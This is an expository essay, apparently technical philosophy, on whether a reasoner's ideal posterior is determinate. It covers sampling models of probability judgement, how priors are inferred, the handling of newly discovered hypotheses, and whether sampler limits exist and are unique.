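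An experimenter who could control the number of draws could work out both q(A) and p(A). The average belief is q(A) after one draw and q(A)² + 2q(A)q(B)p(A) after two, which he can solve for p(A). He could then use the average after three draws to tell how the reasoner treats duplicates. But experimenters rarely know how many hypotheses someone has considered, and after three draws the two reasoners' average beliefs differ by only 0.03.

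*The samplr package* (Castillo, Li and Sanborn, 2026), a guide to software for fitting sampling models, describes experiments that give some indirect evidence about repeats. People name items as if drawing them from a hat and putting each one back, and they almost never name the same item twice in a row. The mind may suppress repeats, or people may leave them out because repeats don't look random. Most sampling models of probability judgement still need repeats, because they equate a hypothesis's probability with its share of the samples. The baker's Markov chain also counts repeats, and it reaches the right posterior because plausibility affects only how often she visits each explanation. The Generate-Evaluate learner who counts duplicates already weights each hypothesis by its plausibility, so counting the repeats gives extra weight to hypotheses that are easier to generate.

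Ease of generation is sometimes informative, so 0.20 is not necessarily the true ideal of both reasoners, nor 0.69 a distortion. A mechanic may think first of a worn belt because worn belts have caused most of the noises he has investigated. If his prior for a worn belt ignores that experience, counting duplicates could improve his judgement, but if his prior already reflects it, he uses the same experience twice. Ease of generation can also come from a passing suggestion, which would shift the limit of the reasoner who counts duplicates but not the other's, so a benchmark criterion for manipulation could treat the two reasoners differently.

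### Turning samples into a reported probability

A further problem arises when a person converts her samples into a number. Suppose that she draws N samples and M of them favour some event. In the Bayesian sampler, the model in which Zhu and colleagues have people pull their reports towards one half, she starts from a generic expectation about what probabilities tend to be, a symmetric Beta distribution with a single parameter β. If β = 1, all probabilities from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and if β is smaller, extreme ones are more likely. Updating this distribution on her samples and taking its mean gives the estimate

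(M + β)/(N + 2β)

This is equivalent to adding β imaginary samples to each side. The Beta distribution is separate from her prior over hypotheses, because she uses the same Beta distribution whether the question is about the weather or a lottery.

If each sample favours the event with probability P, M will be NP on average. The average estimate is therefore (NP + β)/(N + 2β). Writing d for β/(N + 2β) turns this into

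average estimate = (1 − 2d)P + d

The same formula follows from a model that Fintan Costello and Paul Watts call probability theory plus noise, which makes quite different psychological assumptions. In their model, people report the raw share of their samples that show the event, but misread each sample with probability d, for instance by remembering a rainy day as dry. A sample then counts towards the event with probability (1 − d)P + d(1 − P), which equals (1 − 2d)P + d. Zhu and colleagues call the equation d = β/(N + 2β) a bridge condition, because the two models give the same average judgement when it holds. Different combinations of β and N can give the same d. For example, two samples with β = 0.25 and eight samples with β = 1 both give d = 0.1.

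As the sampling budget grows, d shrinks towards zero in the Bayesian sampler, so the estimate approaches P. In the noise model, d is a fixed rate of misreading, which more samples will not reduce. The woman who reported 0.25 after ten samples, two of them favourable, could be following either model. Psychologists have defended theories with the same two limits as these descriptions of her behaviour, so the descriptions are not just a philosopher's contrivance.

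Average estimates alone therefore do not determine a person's underlying probability. Rearranging the formula gives P = (average estimate − d)/(1 − 2d). For an average estimate of 0.30, d = 0.1 implies an underlying probability of 0.20/0.80 = 0.25, and d = 0.2 implies 0.10/0.60 = 0.17. If d is unknown, an average estimate of 0.30 is compatible with every underlying probability from 0 to 0.30.

Even an exact value for P would only be the rate at which favourable samples come to mind. Zhu and colleagues assume that people draw instances in the proportions given by their internal model, but ease of recall can distort those proportions, as it may for words ending in "ing". An experimenter who corrected such judgements perfectly for d would still recover how easily people retrieve the words, which is q(h).

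### What other measurements add

Asking several related questions can reveal d. If a football supporter's underlying probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.50, and d = 0.1, her average reports are 0.30, 0.30 and 0.50, which sum to 1.10. Under these models, the average reports for three exclusive and exhaustive outcomes always sum to 1 + d, as long as d is the same for each question. Asking only about an event and its opposite can't reveal d, because the two errors cancel and the average reports sum to 1 whatever d is.

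Zhu, Newall and colleagues (2022), in *Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments*, asked questions of this form to 45 poker novices, 37 occasional players and 186 experts. Participants estimated how often, in 1,000 deals, the first three shared cards in a game of Texas hold'em would fit various descriptions. In all three groups, people whose estimates came closer to the correct total on one set of questions tended to be more accurate on other sets. The researchers explain the pattern by supposing that some people draw more samples than others, which would make it evidence that larger budgets bring people closer to the probabilities they are sampling from. The correlation does not by itself favour the Bayesian sampler over the noise model, however, because people who misread fewer samples would also be both more coherent and more accurate.

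Inferring d from a sum also assumes that people's estimates drift towards one half. In some experiments they drift towards other values, a pattern Tee, Sundh and colleagues investigated in five experiments in *Capturing Asymmetric Bias in Probability Judgements*. Coherent reports can then still misrepresent the underlying probabilities. If the supporter moved each report a fifth of the way towards one third, because there are three possible results, her reports would sum to exactly 1, but she would overstate every probability below one third, reporting 0.25 as 0.267, for example.

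Zhu and colleagues used judgements of conditional probability, such as how likely frost is on an icy day, to distinguish the two models by the averages they predict. In the noise model, a person counts the icy days in her sample and then the frosty ones among them, and she can misread either. In the Bayesian sampler, she simulates icy days directly and adjusts the share of frosty ones as she would for any other question. The researchers asked 59 people about English weather and combined their answers in ways that should average zero under the noise model. Seven of the eight combinations differed reliably from zero, in the direction the Bayesian sampler predicts. The Bayesian sampler also best explained the average judgements of 40 of the 59 people. When the researchers fitted whole distributions of responses, it did better if they assumed small samples, but its advantage disappeared with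 larger ones. A slightly modified noise model can also match the Bayesian sampler's averages for conditional probabilities.

The variability of repeated answers is more informative, and Sundh, Zhu and colleagues, in *A unified explanation of variability and bias in human probability judgments*, show how to use it. Let m be a person's average answer to a question that she answers several times. In the noise model, misreading happens while she samples, so each sample counts towards the event with probability m, and the variance of her answers is m(1 − m)/N. In the Bayesian sampler, the adjustment comes after the counting and compresses the whole range of possible answers. Someone with no favourable samples still reports d, and someone with only favourable ones reports 1 − d. The variance is then

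(m − d)(1 − d − m)/N = [m(1 − m) − d(1 − d)]/N

In both formulas, the variance is a linear function of m(1 − m) with slope 1/N, which gives the number of samples. The intercept is zero in the noise model and negative in the Bayesian sampler, where its size gives d and hence β.

A single question is not enough to tell a Bayesian sampler from a noisy reasoner. When the average answer is 0.30, a Bayesian sampler with eight samples and β = 1 has a variance of 0.015, and so does a noisy reasoner with fourteen samples. Nearer the ends of the scale, the variances differ. At an average answer of 0.12, the variance is about 0.002 for the Bayesian sampler and 0.0075 for the noisy reasoner. Sundh and colleagues applied their method to existing and new data and found that people seem to draw a small number of samples and then adjust, as the Bayesian sampler predicts. This finding is the best available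 reason to think that the bias would fade with a larger budget, but that conclusion is an extrapolation because it assumes β stays the same when someone draws far more samples than usual. The formulas also treat samples as independent. If successive samples resemble each other, each adds less information, and the regression will underestimate how many there were.

Autocorrelation, the resemblance between successive samples, provides information about the algorithm. If the baker leaves A with probability a and leaves B with probability b, the correlation between one step of her chain and the next is 1 − a − b. Her original chain has a = 1 and b = 0.25, so the correlation is −0.25 and the long-run probability of A is 0.2. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, the correlation is 0 but the long-run probability is still 0.2. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.75, the correlation is −0.25 again but the long-run probability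 is 0.6. Autocorrelation can therefore help to identify how someone moves between hypotheses, but it does not determine the long-run probability of each hypothesis.

Castillo and colleagues combine the current methods in one package, including six Markov chain samplers and the Bayesian sampler. For many of these models, calculating the probability of a person's data is infeasible, so researchers rely on simulation. They pick a model and its parameters at random, generate artificial data, and check whether certain features, such as how often items repeat or the direction reverses, are similar to those in the person's data. After many simulations, the models that most often produce a close match have the most support. Researchers can also train a machine-learning classifier on the simulations to learn which features indicate which model.

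In their worked example, people named heights as if drawing slips of paper from a bag. The classifier misclassified 28 per cent of simulated sequences, even though each came from one of the six candidate samplers. The results also depend on which features the researchers compare and which parameter values they consider plausible in advance. These errors matter less for the ideal posterior, because all six samplers are designed to converge on the distribution they are given. The larger limitation is that the researchers chose that distribution themselves, using a bell curve with a mean of 176.4 derived from the participants' answers. The comparison therefore helps to identify the algorithm once the target distribution is known, but does not recover both at once.

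Other misclassifications would matter more. *Formalizing Neurath's Ship* (2016) models people as learning causal structure by making small edits to their current hypothesis. When the researchers simulated learners who favoured edits towards more probable structures, their fitting procedure often misclassified them as learners who edit at random. With unlimited time, a random editor would have no tendency to settle on probable structures, so this error would change the ideal posterior attributed to the learner as well as the algorithm.

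Measuring one component separately helps to distinguish it from the others. When someone estimates a distance, for example, a Bayesian model combines her prior with what she sees and weights each by its precision. If both became less precise by the same factor, her average estimates would not change. *Inverse decision-making using neural amortized Bayesian actors* (2024) reports that the two kinds of uncertainty are hard to tell apart for this reason, and resolves most of the problem by fixing perceptual uncertainty at a known value. In practice, that value would come from a separate test of perception. *PriorProbe* (2026) studies how people read facial expressions, and links a person's judgements into a chain whose stationary distribution is supposed to be her prior.

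A similar approach could separate p(h) from q(h). An experimenter could estimate q(h) by asking people to list the explanations that come to mind, and estimate p(h) by asking others to compare supplied explanations. Together, the two estimates would predict what people conclude when they must think of explanations themselves. The prediction would still depend on how people treat duplicates, but with ten draws instead of three, the difference in the example above would be 0.26, which is large enough to detect.

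### Priors and goals

Even if all these methods succeed and someone knows exactly what a person would answer in every situation, a theorem about goals suggests that the person's prior could remain undetermined. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) consider an observer who tries to infer what a person wants from what she does. Her policy specifies her action in every situation, and her reward function represents her goals. A planner, which contains all her rationality and biases, turns the reward function into the policy. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof is simply that a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce that policy. They assume that the observer knows the whole policy from the start, so watching her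 for longer cannot help.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem either, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest. One is that the person wants nothing and just follows her policy. Another is that she wants to do exactly what she does at each moment and succeeds perfectly, and a third is that she wants the opposite and fails perfectly. Each adds very little to a description of the policy, which any explanation has to reproduce. A realistic account of her goals and biases has to specify much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number sways her when she prices chocolate or wine. They conclude that inferring goals requires "normative assumptions" about what counts as approximately rational behaviour, which observation alone cannot supply. Their argument that realistic accounts are more complex is informal, and they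 present it as a conjecture.

The theorem carries over to belief if we replace the reward function with a prior and the planner with an algorithm. For any set of judgements and any prior, there is an algorithm that produces those judgements from that prior, though it may do so by ignoring the prior. For example, the baker would give exactly the same answers if her prior for too little kneading were 0.6 instead of 0.4 and her algorithm swapped the priors of her two explanations before applying Bayes' rule.

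No psychologist would take the swapping baker seriously, and the sampling literature can mostly ignore her. Its models allow only a few kinds of algorithm, so a third draw can reveal how someone treats duplicates, and a regression can recover N and β. There is also some reason to believe these restrictions, because they led to predictions about variance and conditional probability that might have failed. In this respect, psychologists are much better off than an observer who knows only the policy and has no theory of planners.

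But successful predictions support a formula for what people will say, and the formula does not determine which of its parts are beliefs and which are errors. For the reasoner who counts duplicates, we could know that her average belief in A starts at 0.90 and falls towards 0.69 as she thinks longer, and still describe her in two ways. We could say that she really finds A improbable and that counting repeats misleads her, or that her considered opinion of A is 0.69 and the 0.2 is only an intermediate quantity in her reasoning. Both descriptions predict the same answers at every budget.

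People provide more evidence than their policy alone, which is all the theorem uses. If someone shows this woman both explanations and she says that B is four times as probable, most of us would take that as her opinion and regard the effect of repetition as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree in such assessments of one another, and infer that people share normative assumptions. But they also cite work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which participants disagreed about the rational answer to a gambling problem, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. The woman might likewise reject the influence of repetition if it is described as being swayed by whatever keeps popping into her head, but accept it if it is described as trusting her experience. If her answer does depend on the description, an investigator who sets her ideal posterior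 at 0.20 has decided for her which of her habits to correct.

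## Checking whether new hypotheses leave the prior determinate

The woman who counts duplicates already has both explanations in front of her, so the only question is how she should weigh them. With more time to think, a person often comes up with explanations that she did not have at the start. Modellers say that such a reasoner generates hypotheses on the fly, but the phrase covers two situations. In the first, she already has a rule that gives every possible hypothesis a prior, and she only lists more of them as she thinks. Her ideal posterior can then be well defined even if the list is endless. In the second, she has no such rule, and even one new hypothesis without a prior can leave the posterior undetermined.

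### Spaces that a rule defines

A grammar, in this sense, is a set of rules for building hypotheses out of parts, with a probability attached to each rule. Suppose the baker knows four possible causes of a flat loaf. To build an explanation, she picks one of the four, each with probability 1/4, and then either stops or adds another cause in the same way, with probability 1/2 for each option. The explanation "dead yeast" has a prior of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8, and "dead yeast, then a cold kitchen" has 1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64. She can always add another cause, so there are infinitely many explanations, but their priors sum to 1. She has probably never considered any particular chain of seven causes, yet each one already has a prior of (1/8)⁷, about one in two million. With more computation, she can write out more explanations, but their priors don't change.

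Some grammars assign probability to explanations that never end, so they need a correction. Suppose each unfinished part turns into two unfinished parts with probability 0.6 and into a single cause with probability 0.4. The probability x that the construction ever ends then satisfies x = 0.4 + 0.6x². The relevant solution is the smaller one, 2/3, so the priors of the finished explanations sum to only 2/3. Dividing each of them by 2/3 makes them sum to 1, but the grammar doesn't include this step.

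The Chinese restaurant process does for groupings what a grammar does for explanations. Suppose that the baker sorts her failed loaves into types without knowing how many types there are. Each loaf is like a customer entering a restaurant with unlimited tables, and customers at the same table belong to the same type. The first customer sits anywhere. Once n customers have sat down, the next one joins an occupied table with probability

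(number of people at that table)/(n + α)

and opens a new table with probability α/(n + α). The number α, called the concentration, controls how readily new types appear.

Take α = 1 and the grouping that puts loaves 1 and 2 together and loaf 3 apart. If the loaves arrive in the order 1, 2, 3, loaf 2 joins loaf 1 with probability 1/2 and loaf 3 then opens a new table with probability 1/3, which gives 1/6. In the order 1, 3, 2, loaf 3 opens a new table with probability 1/2 and loaf 2 then joins loaf 1 with probability 1/3, which also gives 1/6. The other four orders give the same result. For any number of items, the probability of a grouping with K groups of sizes n₁ to n_K is

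α^K (n₁ − 1)! … (n_K − 1)! / [α(α + 1) … (α + n − 1)]

which depends on the sizes of the groups but not on the order of arrival. Statisticians call this property exchangeability.

The process also stays consistent as the set of loaves grows. Before loaf 3 arrives, loaves 1 and 2 share a type with probability 1/2. Afterwards, all three share a type with probability 1/3, and only loaves 1 and 2 share one with probability 1/6, so the total probability that loaves 1 and 2 share a type is still 1/2. By the Kolmogorov extension theorem, when the distributions for every finite number of items agree in this way, exactly one distribution over the infinite sequence matches them all. The baker therefore has a single prior over the groupings of all the loaves she could ever bake, although nobody could write it out.

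A small change removes the exchangeability. Suppose each loaf after the first opens a new group with fixed probability 1/2, and otherwise joins an existing group with probability proportional to its size. In the order 1, 2, 3, the same grouping, with loaves 1 and 2 together and loaf 3 alone, now has probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. In the order 1, 3, 2, loaf 3 opens a group with probability 1/2, loaf 2 joins an existing group with probability 1/2, and the group it joins is loaf 1's with probability 1/2 because the two groups are the same size. The grouping then has probability 1/8.

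For any one order of arrival, this altered rule still defines a single prior, because adding a loaf at the end of the line never changes the probabilities of earlier groupings. Adding one in the middle does change them. If loaf 3 comes straight after loaf 1, the two share a type with probability 1/2, but if loaf 2 comes between them, the probability falls to 3/8. This may be harmless if the loaves are in the order they left the oven, since that is a fact about them that the baker could reasonably consider relevant. But if they are in the order she happens to remember them, her prior depends on that order, and two runs of the same reasoning can end in different posteriors. Early customers in the restaurant process also influence where later ones sit, but that influence is part of the prior over groupings of loaves and does not make the prior itself uncertain.

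After three loaves, a baker with α = 1 gives a probability of 1/4 that the next loaf will be a new type. To compute a posterior, she also needs to know how a loaf of an unknown type is likely to look and smell. Models of this kind add a second fixed distribution from which each new type's characteristics are drawn. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, suggest a similar reading of Sandy Zabell's work on sampling species, where the next animal may belong to a species nobody has seen. On that reading, the probabilities attach to hypotheses abstract enough to fit whatever turns up. So a naturalist can have a definite prior for a beetle that surprises her, provided she can describe it by size, colour and other features she already uses.

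### What updating cannot supply

The difficulty starts with hypotheses that the reasoner's rules cannot build. Bayes' rule cannot add them, because it only revises probabilities she already has.

Wu (2026), in *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes*, bases a broader argument on this limitation. Wu argues that updating leaves three things unexplained about the causal claims whose probabilities a learner revises: how experience supplies the content of such a claim, how the learner organizes cases so that she can use the claim generally, and what makes her believe it instead of merely supposing it. One illustration comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who described someone looking at a cloth by candlelight and revising her probabilities that it is green, blue or violet. Jeffrey's rule spreads these revisions through her other beliefs, but it does not explain how she acquired the idea of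 violet. Wu defends David Hume's view that the idea of causal necessity comes from feeling the mind pass from one event to another that usually accompanies it.

Wu is right about the update rule, but the argument does not show that a posterior is indeterminate, and Wu does not claim that it does. The baker's posterior for dead yeast can be 0.8 even if nobody can explain how she acquired the idea of yeast. Two people with the same prior and likelihoods have the same posterior whether or not either of them feels the transition Hume describes. Wu also discusses a model by Goodman, Ullman and Tenenbaum in which an initially meaningless symbol acquires the role of an intervention as the model learns causal laws. A learner like that can gain a new concept while her underlying language and priors stay fixed. Wu's argument does rule out Bayes' rule as the reason a person has a definite prior for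 a new hypothesis, so if she has one, something else about her must determine it.

One of Wu's formal examples bears on how to look for that something. Two systems see one example, infer the same hidden setting (either 0 or 1), and report identical probabilities for it. Only one of them copies the setting into the memory that its classifier uses. If an experimenter writes the correct setting into both memories, both systems classify perfectly, but without this help, the system that doesn't copy the setting is right only half the time on average. Similarly, if a psychologist tells the baker about old flour and records how seriously she takes it, this doesn't show that she would ever have thought of it herself.

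One could therefore adopt an extension rule that leaves out old flour because the baker cannot build that hypothesis from what she has now. Her ideal posterior would then be well defined, with probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8. But it would give old flour a probability of zero even if old flour had ruined the loaf, and few people would accept that as what she would believe after thinking it through.

### Keeping a place for the unknown

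Abner Shimony proposed in 1970 that a reasoner should include a catch-all hypothesis that none of the hypotheses she has stated is true. Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016), in *New Theory about Old Evidence*, develop this idea into open-minded Bayesianism. If the catch-all has probability τ, the stated hypotheses share the remaining 1 − τ. When a new hypothesis appears, the reasoner takes its prior from the catch-all's probability and leaves the catch-all with the rest. She then works out how well the new hypothesis explains the evidence she already has.

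In their example, a food inspector tests five restaurant dishes for salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1 per cent chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20 per cent chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. This has probability 10⁻¹⁰ for a careful kitchen and 0.00032 for a careless one, so with equal priors she becomes almost certain that the kitchen is careless. But five positives are improbable even for a careless kitchen, so she considers that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive. If all three hypotheses have equal priors, contaminated strips are 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen, whose posterior falls from nearly 1 to about 0.0003 even though she has not tested another dish.

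Shimony thought that the catch-all should have no numerical prior, and Wenmackers and Romeijn agree. The catch-all contains no specific theory, so the inspector has no basis for judging how probable it is, and she can't work out from "none of the above" how probable five positive tests are. In one version of Wenmackers and Romeijn's method, she carries the unknown quantities through her calculations as symbols. In another, she leaves them out and treats every probability as conditional on the truth being among the hypotheses she has stated. They prefer a combination, in which she ignores the catch-all until a new hypothesis appears. In every version she can compare two stated hypotheses, because the unknown quantities cancel from the ratio of their probabilities, but she never gets a number for either one on its own.

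Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this as a drawback of being open to new hypotheses. Their advice is reasonable for a scientist, who can say which models she has compared. But it gives up a lot as a definition of an ideal posterior, because it makes each of the inspector's two answers about the kitchen correct for the list of hypotheses she had at the time. Unlimited computation was supposed to make her belief independent of which hypotheses she had found time to consider.

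Steele and Stefánsson doubt that the catch-all is well defined for the person who uses it. To understand "everything else", she seems to need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, but by assumption she cannot articulate some of them. One reply is that the full set belongs to the modeller, who knows which possibilities the person has overlooked and can describe her as implicitly giving them zero probability. They accept that this is useful for some purposes, but they want to model the person's own perspective. The same concern counts against the reply here, because an ideal posterior computed over the modeller's possibilities would be partly the modeller's.

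### Old odds and the newcomer's share

Suppose that a gardener has two explanations for the yellow leaves on her tomato plants, too much water (A) and poor soil (B), with priors of 0.75 and 0.25. A neighbour then mentions a virus (C) that she had never heard of. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, propose a rule for such cases. They are economists who infer beliefs from choices, and they assume that a person's preferences, conditional on the possibilities she already recognised, do not change when she discovers more. It follows that the relative probabilities of the old possibilities stay the same. If the virus takes a share c, the gardener's new priors are

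A: 0.75(1 − c)  B: 0.25(1 − c)  C: c

The odds on A against B are 3 to 1 for every value of c between 0 and 1, so the rule does not determine c.

The choice of c can greatly affect the posterior. Suppose that yellow leaves have probability 0.2 if the gardener overwaters, 0.4 if the soil is poor and 0.8 if the plants have the virus. The posterior for the virus is 0.26 with c = 0.1 and 0.76 with c = 0.5, while the posterior odds on A against B are 3 to 2 in both cases. So if the rule is right, the gardener has a determinate answer to whether overwatering is a more likely cause than poor soil, but not to what is wrong with her plants.

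Strong evidence reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The inspector's five positive tests favour contaminated strips over a careless kitchen by 3,125 to 1, so she will blame the strips over a wide range of priors. But if she starts with even odds between the two kinds of kitchen and gives contaminated strips less than about one chance in 6,000, she should still blame the kitchen. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that she could use base rates to set the prior after the fact. That would be sensible if she had the manufacturer's records, but they would be new evidence, and the ideal posterior is supposed to come from more computation alone.

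They also describe an option that needs no records. If N hypotheses had equal priors, the new one can be given a prior of 1/(N + 1), so that all the priors are equal again. The result does not depend on the order in which the hypotheses arrived, but it does depend on how the inspector counts them. If she counts contamination of the strips at the factory and in her bag as separate hypotheses, the total prior for contaminated strips is one half instead of one third.

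### Discoveries that change the old odds

Becoming aware of a new hypothesis may change even the odds between old ones. Anna Mahtani (2021), in *Awareness Growth and Dispositional Attitudes*, imagines a guest in a flat who hears someone singing in the shower. She thinks it must be either the landlord or Bob, his tenant, and considers them equally likely. Then she realises there may be a second tenant. Before this, the landlord was as probable as Bob and as probable as "a tenant", because Bob was the only tenant she had in mind. If the second tenant now has a nonzero probability, "a tenant" is more probable than Bob, so the landlord can no longer be as probable as both.

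Steele and Stefánsson offer a similar example. You see your partner enter your best friend's house on an evening when she said she would be working late, and you conclude that they are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. The suggestion makes an affair less probable relative to their being warm friends, although you had already considered both possibilities.

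Suppose you had given an affair a probability of 0.6, a warm friendship 0.3 and a mere acquaintance 0.1, and you now give the party 0.5. The earlier probabilities shrink to 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. But people who plan a party for you together are presumably warm friends, so warm friendship now has a probability of 0.15 + 0.5 = 0.65. The odds of an affair against warm friendship were 2 to 1 and are now less than 1 to 2, but the odds of an affair against warm friendship without a party are still 2 to 1. A defender of the rule can therefore keep it by applying it only to possibilities that exclude the new one, which is close to how Karni and Vierø set up their model. Steele and Stefánsson grant that the rule may be defensible in such restricted settings, but they leave open whether a discovery could rationally change the odds among the old possibilities even then.

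They argue that the restriction does not help when someone draws a new distinction within possibilities she already had. In their example, you are wondering whether a local cinema will show a thriller or a comedy. You then realise that the film's language could be easy or difficult. You consider the owner simple-minded, so you expect easy language, and you associate easy language with thrillers. For illustration, suppose that thrillers and comedies were equally likely at first, that easy language now has probability 0.8, and that 70 per cent of easy films and 30 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers. The probability of a thriller rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. The odds between the two genres have changed even though no probability went to a possibility outside the original two.

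Steele and Stefánsson argue that this is more than a correction of careless reasoning. You already knew what the owner was like, and so had most of what the inference required, but the new distinction supplied the missing link. Another defence splits the episode into two steps, in which awareness first grows without changing the old odds and further learning then changes them, but they find this artificial because nothing happens between the steps that you could have learned from. They conclude that there is no general way to separate the beliefs that growing awareness affects from those it leaves alone. In a generalisation that Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) helped to develop, a discovery can even rule out states that the person had thought possible.

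The cinema example counts against the rule but is fairly good evidence that the ideal posterior is well defined. Before you drew the distinction, you already had an opinion of the owner and associated easy language with thrillers. Together these largely determine what you should conclude from the distinction, so someone could have predicted your new odds from facts about you. The gardener had no comparable opinions about the virus. A discovery can therefore have a determinate result even if it changes the old odds, and can lack one even if it leaves them unchanged.

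### Newcomers without end

With unlimited time, a person might keep thinking of new hypotheses forever. Suppose the gardener has a definite policy for handling them. The first hypothesis starts with all the probability, and each new one takes a quarter of the total while the earlier hypotheses keep their relative odds.

If she thinks of the hypotheses in the order A, B, C, then A starts at 1, falls to 0.75 when she adds B and falls to 0.5625 when she adds C. If the order is C, B, A, then A gets 0.25. In both cases she follows the same policy, obeys Karni and Vierø's rule at each step and ends with the same three hypotheses. Yet her prior for overwatering is more than twice as high in the first case, only because she thought of it sooner. The prior itself is therefore path-dependent before any evidence comes in, and evidence that fits all three hypotheses equally well would not change the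 gap.

If new hypotheses are added without end and each starts with a prior of 0.25, the first hypothesis has a prior of 0.75ⁿ after n additions. This is 0.056 after ten and approaches zero. The prior of every later hypothesis also shrinks toward zero. The priors sum to 1 at each stage, but their limits are all zero and so don't form a probability distribution, which means the gardener never settles on a prior.

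More generally, if the newcomers take shares c₁, c₂, c₃ and so on, each less than 1, the first hypothesis keeps

(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂)(1 − c₃) …

This product stays above zero only if the shares have a finite sum. Each factor 1 − c is at most e^(−c), so the product is at most e^(−S), where S is the sum of the shares, and an infinite sum makes the product zero. If the sum is finite, the shares after some point add up to less than one half. The factors after that point then multiply to more than one half, because their product is at least 1 minus the sum of their shares.

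| Shares of successive newcomers | First hypothesis after 2 newcomers | After 10 | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, … | 0.563 | 0.056 | 0 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, … (equal priors) | 0.333 | 0.091 | 0 |
| 1/4, 1/8, 1/16, … | 0.656 | 0.578 | 0.578 |

The shares in the last row sum to one half, and the limiting priors of all the hypotheses sum to 1, so this policy does have a limiting distribution. But order still matters, since overwatering ends with 0.58 if the gardener thinks of it first and 0.19 if she thinks of it second.

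A finite sum also means that late hypotheses must get very small shares. John Earman worried that taking theories out of a catch-all would leave late ones with priors too low to compete. Wenmackers and Romeijn answer that the worry does not arise as long as the catch-all has no definite value, but then nothing keeps the sum of the shares finite either. A reasoner who expects endless new hypotheses must therefore give the late ones low priors or let the shares of the early ones shrink toward zero. A low prior is often tolerable, because a theory with a prior of one in a million can still win if it makes the evidence a billion times more probable than its rivals do.

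Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism*, found a different problem: hypotheses added late can gain too much weight. An open-minded reasoner who has the true hypothesis on her list will come to predict correctly as data accumulate if only finitely many more hypotheses are added. An endless stream of new hypotheses can prevent this, even if each has half the prior of the one before, so that the true hypothesis keeps a positive prior forever. Suppose a coin is fair and, after twenty tosses, someone proposes a hypothesis made to match them exactly. The fair-coin hypothesis gives those tosses a probability of about one in a million, and the new hypothesis gives them a probability of 1. Even if the new hypothesis has a prior a thousand times smaller, its posterior is about a thousand times larger, so its prediction for the next toss dominates. By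 the time further tosses have discredited it, another hypothesis made the same way can have replaced it.

This failure occurs only if the data keep growing. If a gardener thinks forever about the same yellow leaves, the probability of the evidence under each old hypothesis stays fixed, and no new hypothesis can give that evidence a probability above 1. If her priors converge to a limiting distribution, her posterior converges too, as long as at least one hypothesis with a positive limiting prior gives the evidence a positive probability. Sterkenburg and de Heide's remedy would not suit her. They limit the priors of new hypotheses and stipulate that each one gives the past data the same probability as the reasoner herself gave them, so that old evidence cannot favour it. All the gardener's evidence is old, so the virus hypothesis could never gain support by explaining the leaves well.

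Order stops mattering if each hypothesis has a fixed weight and each newcomer's share is its weight divided by the new total weight on the list. If A, B and C have weights of 3, 1 and 2, A ends up with 3/6 = 0.5 in every order. A reasoner who always keeps the old odds and whose final priors never depend on order must behave as if she had such weights. Her odds on A against B must be the same whether or not C is on the list, and the same holds for every other pair, so she can give A a weight of 1 and each other hypothesis a weight equal to its odds against A. If the weights of all the hypotheses she could ever think of have a finite sum, they define a prior over the whole collection. Her space then works like one defined by a grammar, even if every new hypothesis surprises her.

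Whether the gardener has a weight for the virus before she hears of it depends on how she is disposed to react. If she would give it the same weight whether she heard of it before or after she thought of poor soil, and whether it came from her neighbour or from a leaflet advertising a spray, after allowing for each source's reliability, there would be good reason to say that she had that weight all along. The weight would also have to persist from one occasion to the next, which is doubtful if people build a new model for each question. If she would give the virus 0.1 when the neighbour mentions it in passing and 0.5 when the leaflet shows it in colour, and would be content with either figure afterwards, then nothing about her makes either figure her prior.

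## Checking that the limit exists and is the same on every run

A reasoner can lack an ideal posterior even if they never think of a new hypothesis. The baker's chain settles at 0.2 for too little kneading and 0.8 for dead yeast wherever it starts, but some natural-looking changes make a sampler never settle or settle on different values in different runs. Its output can still look ordinary, so each kind of failure needs its own check.

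### Local beliefs that do not fit together

Suppose a host wonders whether two friends, Ann and Ben, will come to dinner. She thinks Ann will do the same as Ben with probability 0.8, whatever he does. She also thinks Ben is equally likely to come or stay at home, whatever Ann does. Each belief is reasonable by itself, but no joint distribution (an assignment of probabilities to the four possible combinations) fits both. If Ann usually does the same as Ben, then learning that Ann is coming should make the host think Ben is more likely to come, which contradicts her belief about Ben.

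She can still draw samples. She imagines some combination, picks one friend, redraws that friend's decision from her belief about it, and repeats. Statisticians call this pseudo-Gibbs sampling, because ordinary Gibbs sampling does the same thing with local beliefs that do come from one joint distribution. Just after she redraws Ann, the friends agree with probability 0.8. Just after she redraws Ben, they agree with probability 0.5, because a fair coin matches anything half the time. If she chooses at random which friend to reconsider, the long-run probability of agreement is

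0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65

and if she reconsiders Ann two thirds of the time, it is 0.7.

The host's beliefs are a numerical version of an example from Heckerman, Chickering and colleagues (2000), in *Dependency Networks for Collaborative Filtering and Data Visualization*. A dependency network is a collection of local beliefs, one for each variable given the others, that need not come from a single joint distribution. They prove that a sampler that updates the variables in a fixed order has exactly one stationary distribution if the variables are discrete and every local belief gives every value a positive probability. This holds even when the beliefs are inconsistent, but the distribution then depends on the order. Takabatake and Akaho (2026), in *Reconsidering Dependency Networks from an Information Geometry Perspective*, add that under a fixed order the sampler ends up cycling through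 a series of distributions, one for each variable, while under a random order it converges to a single distribution.

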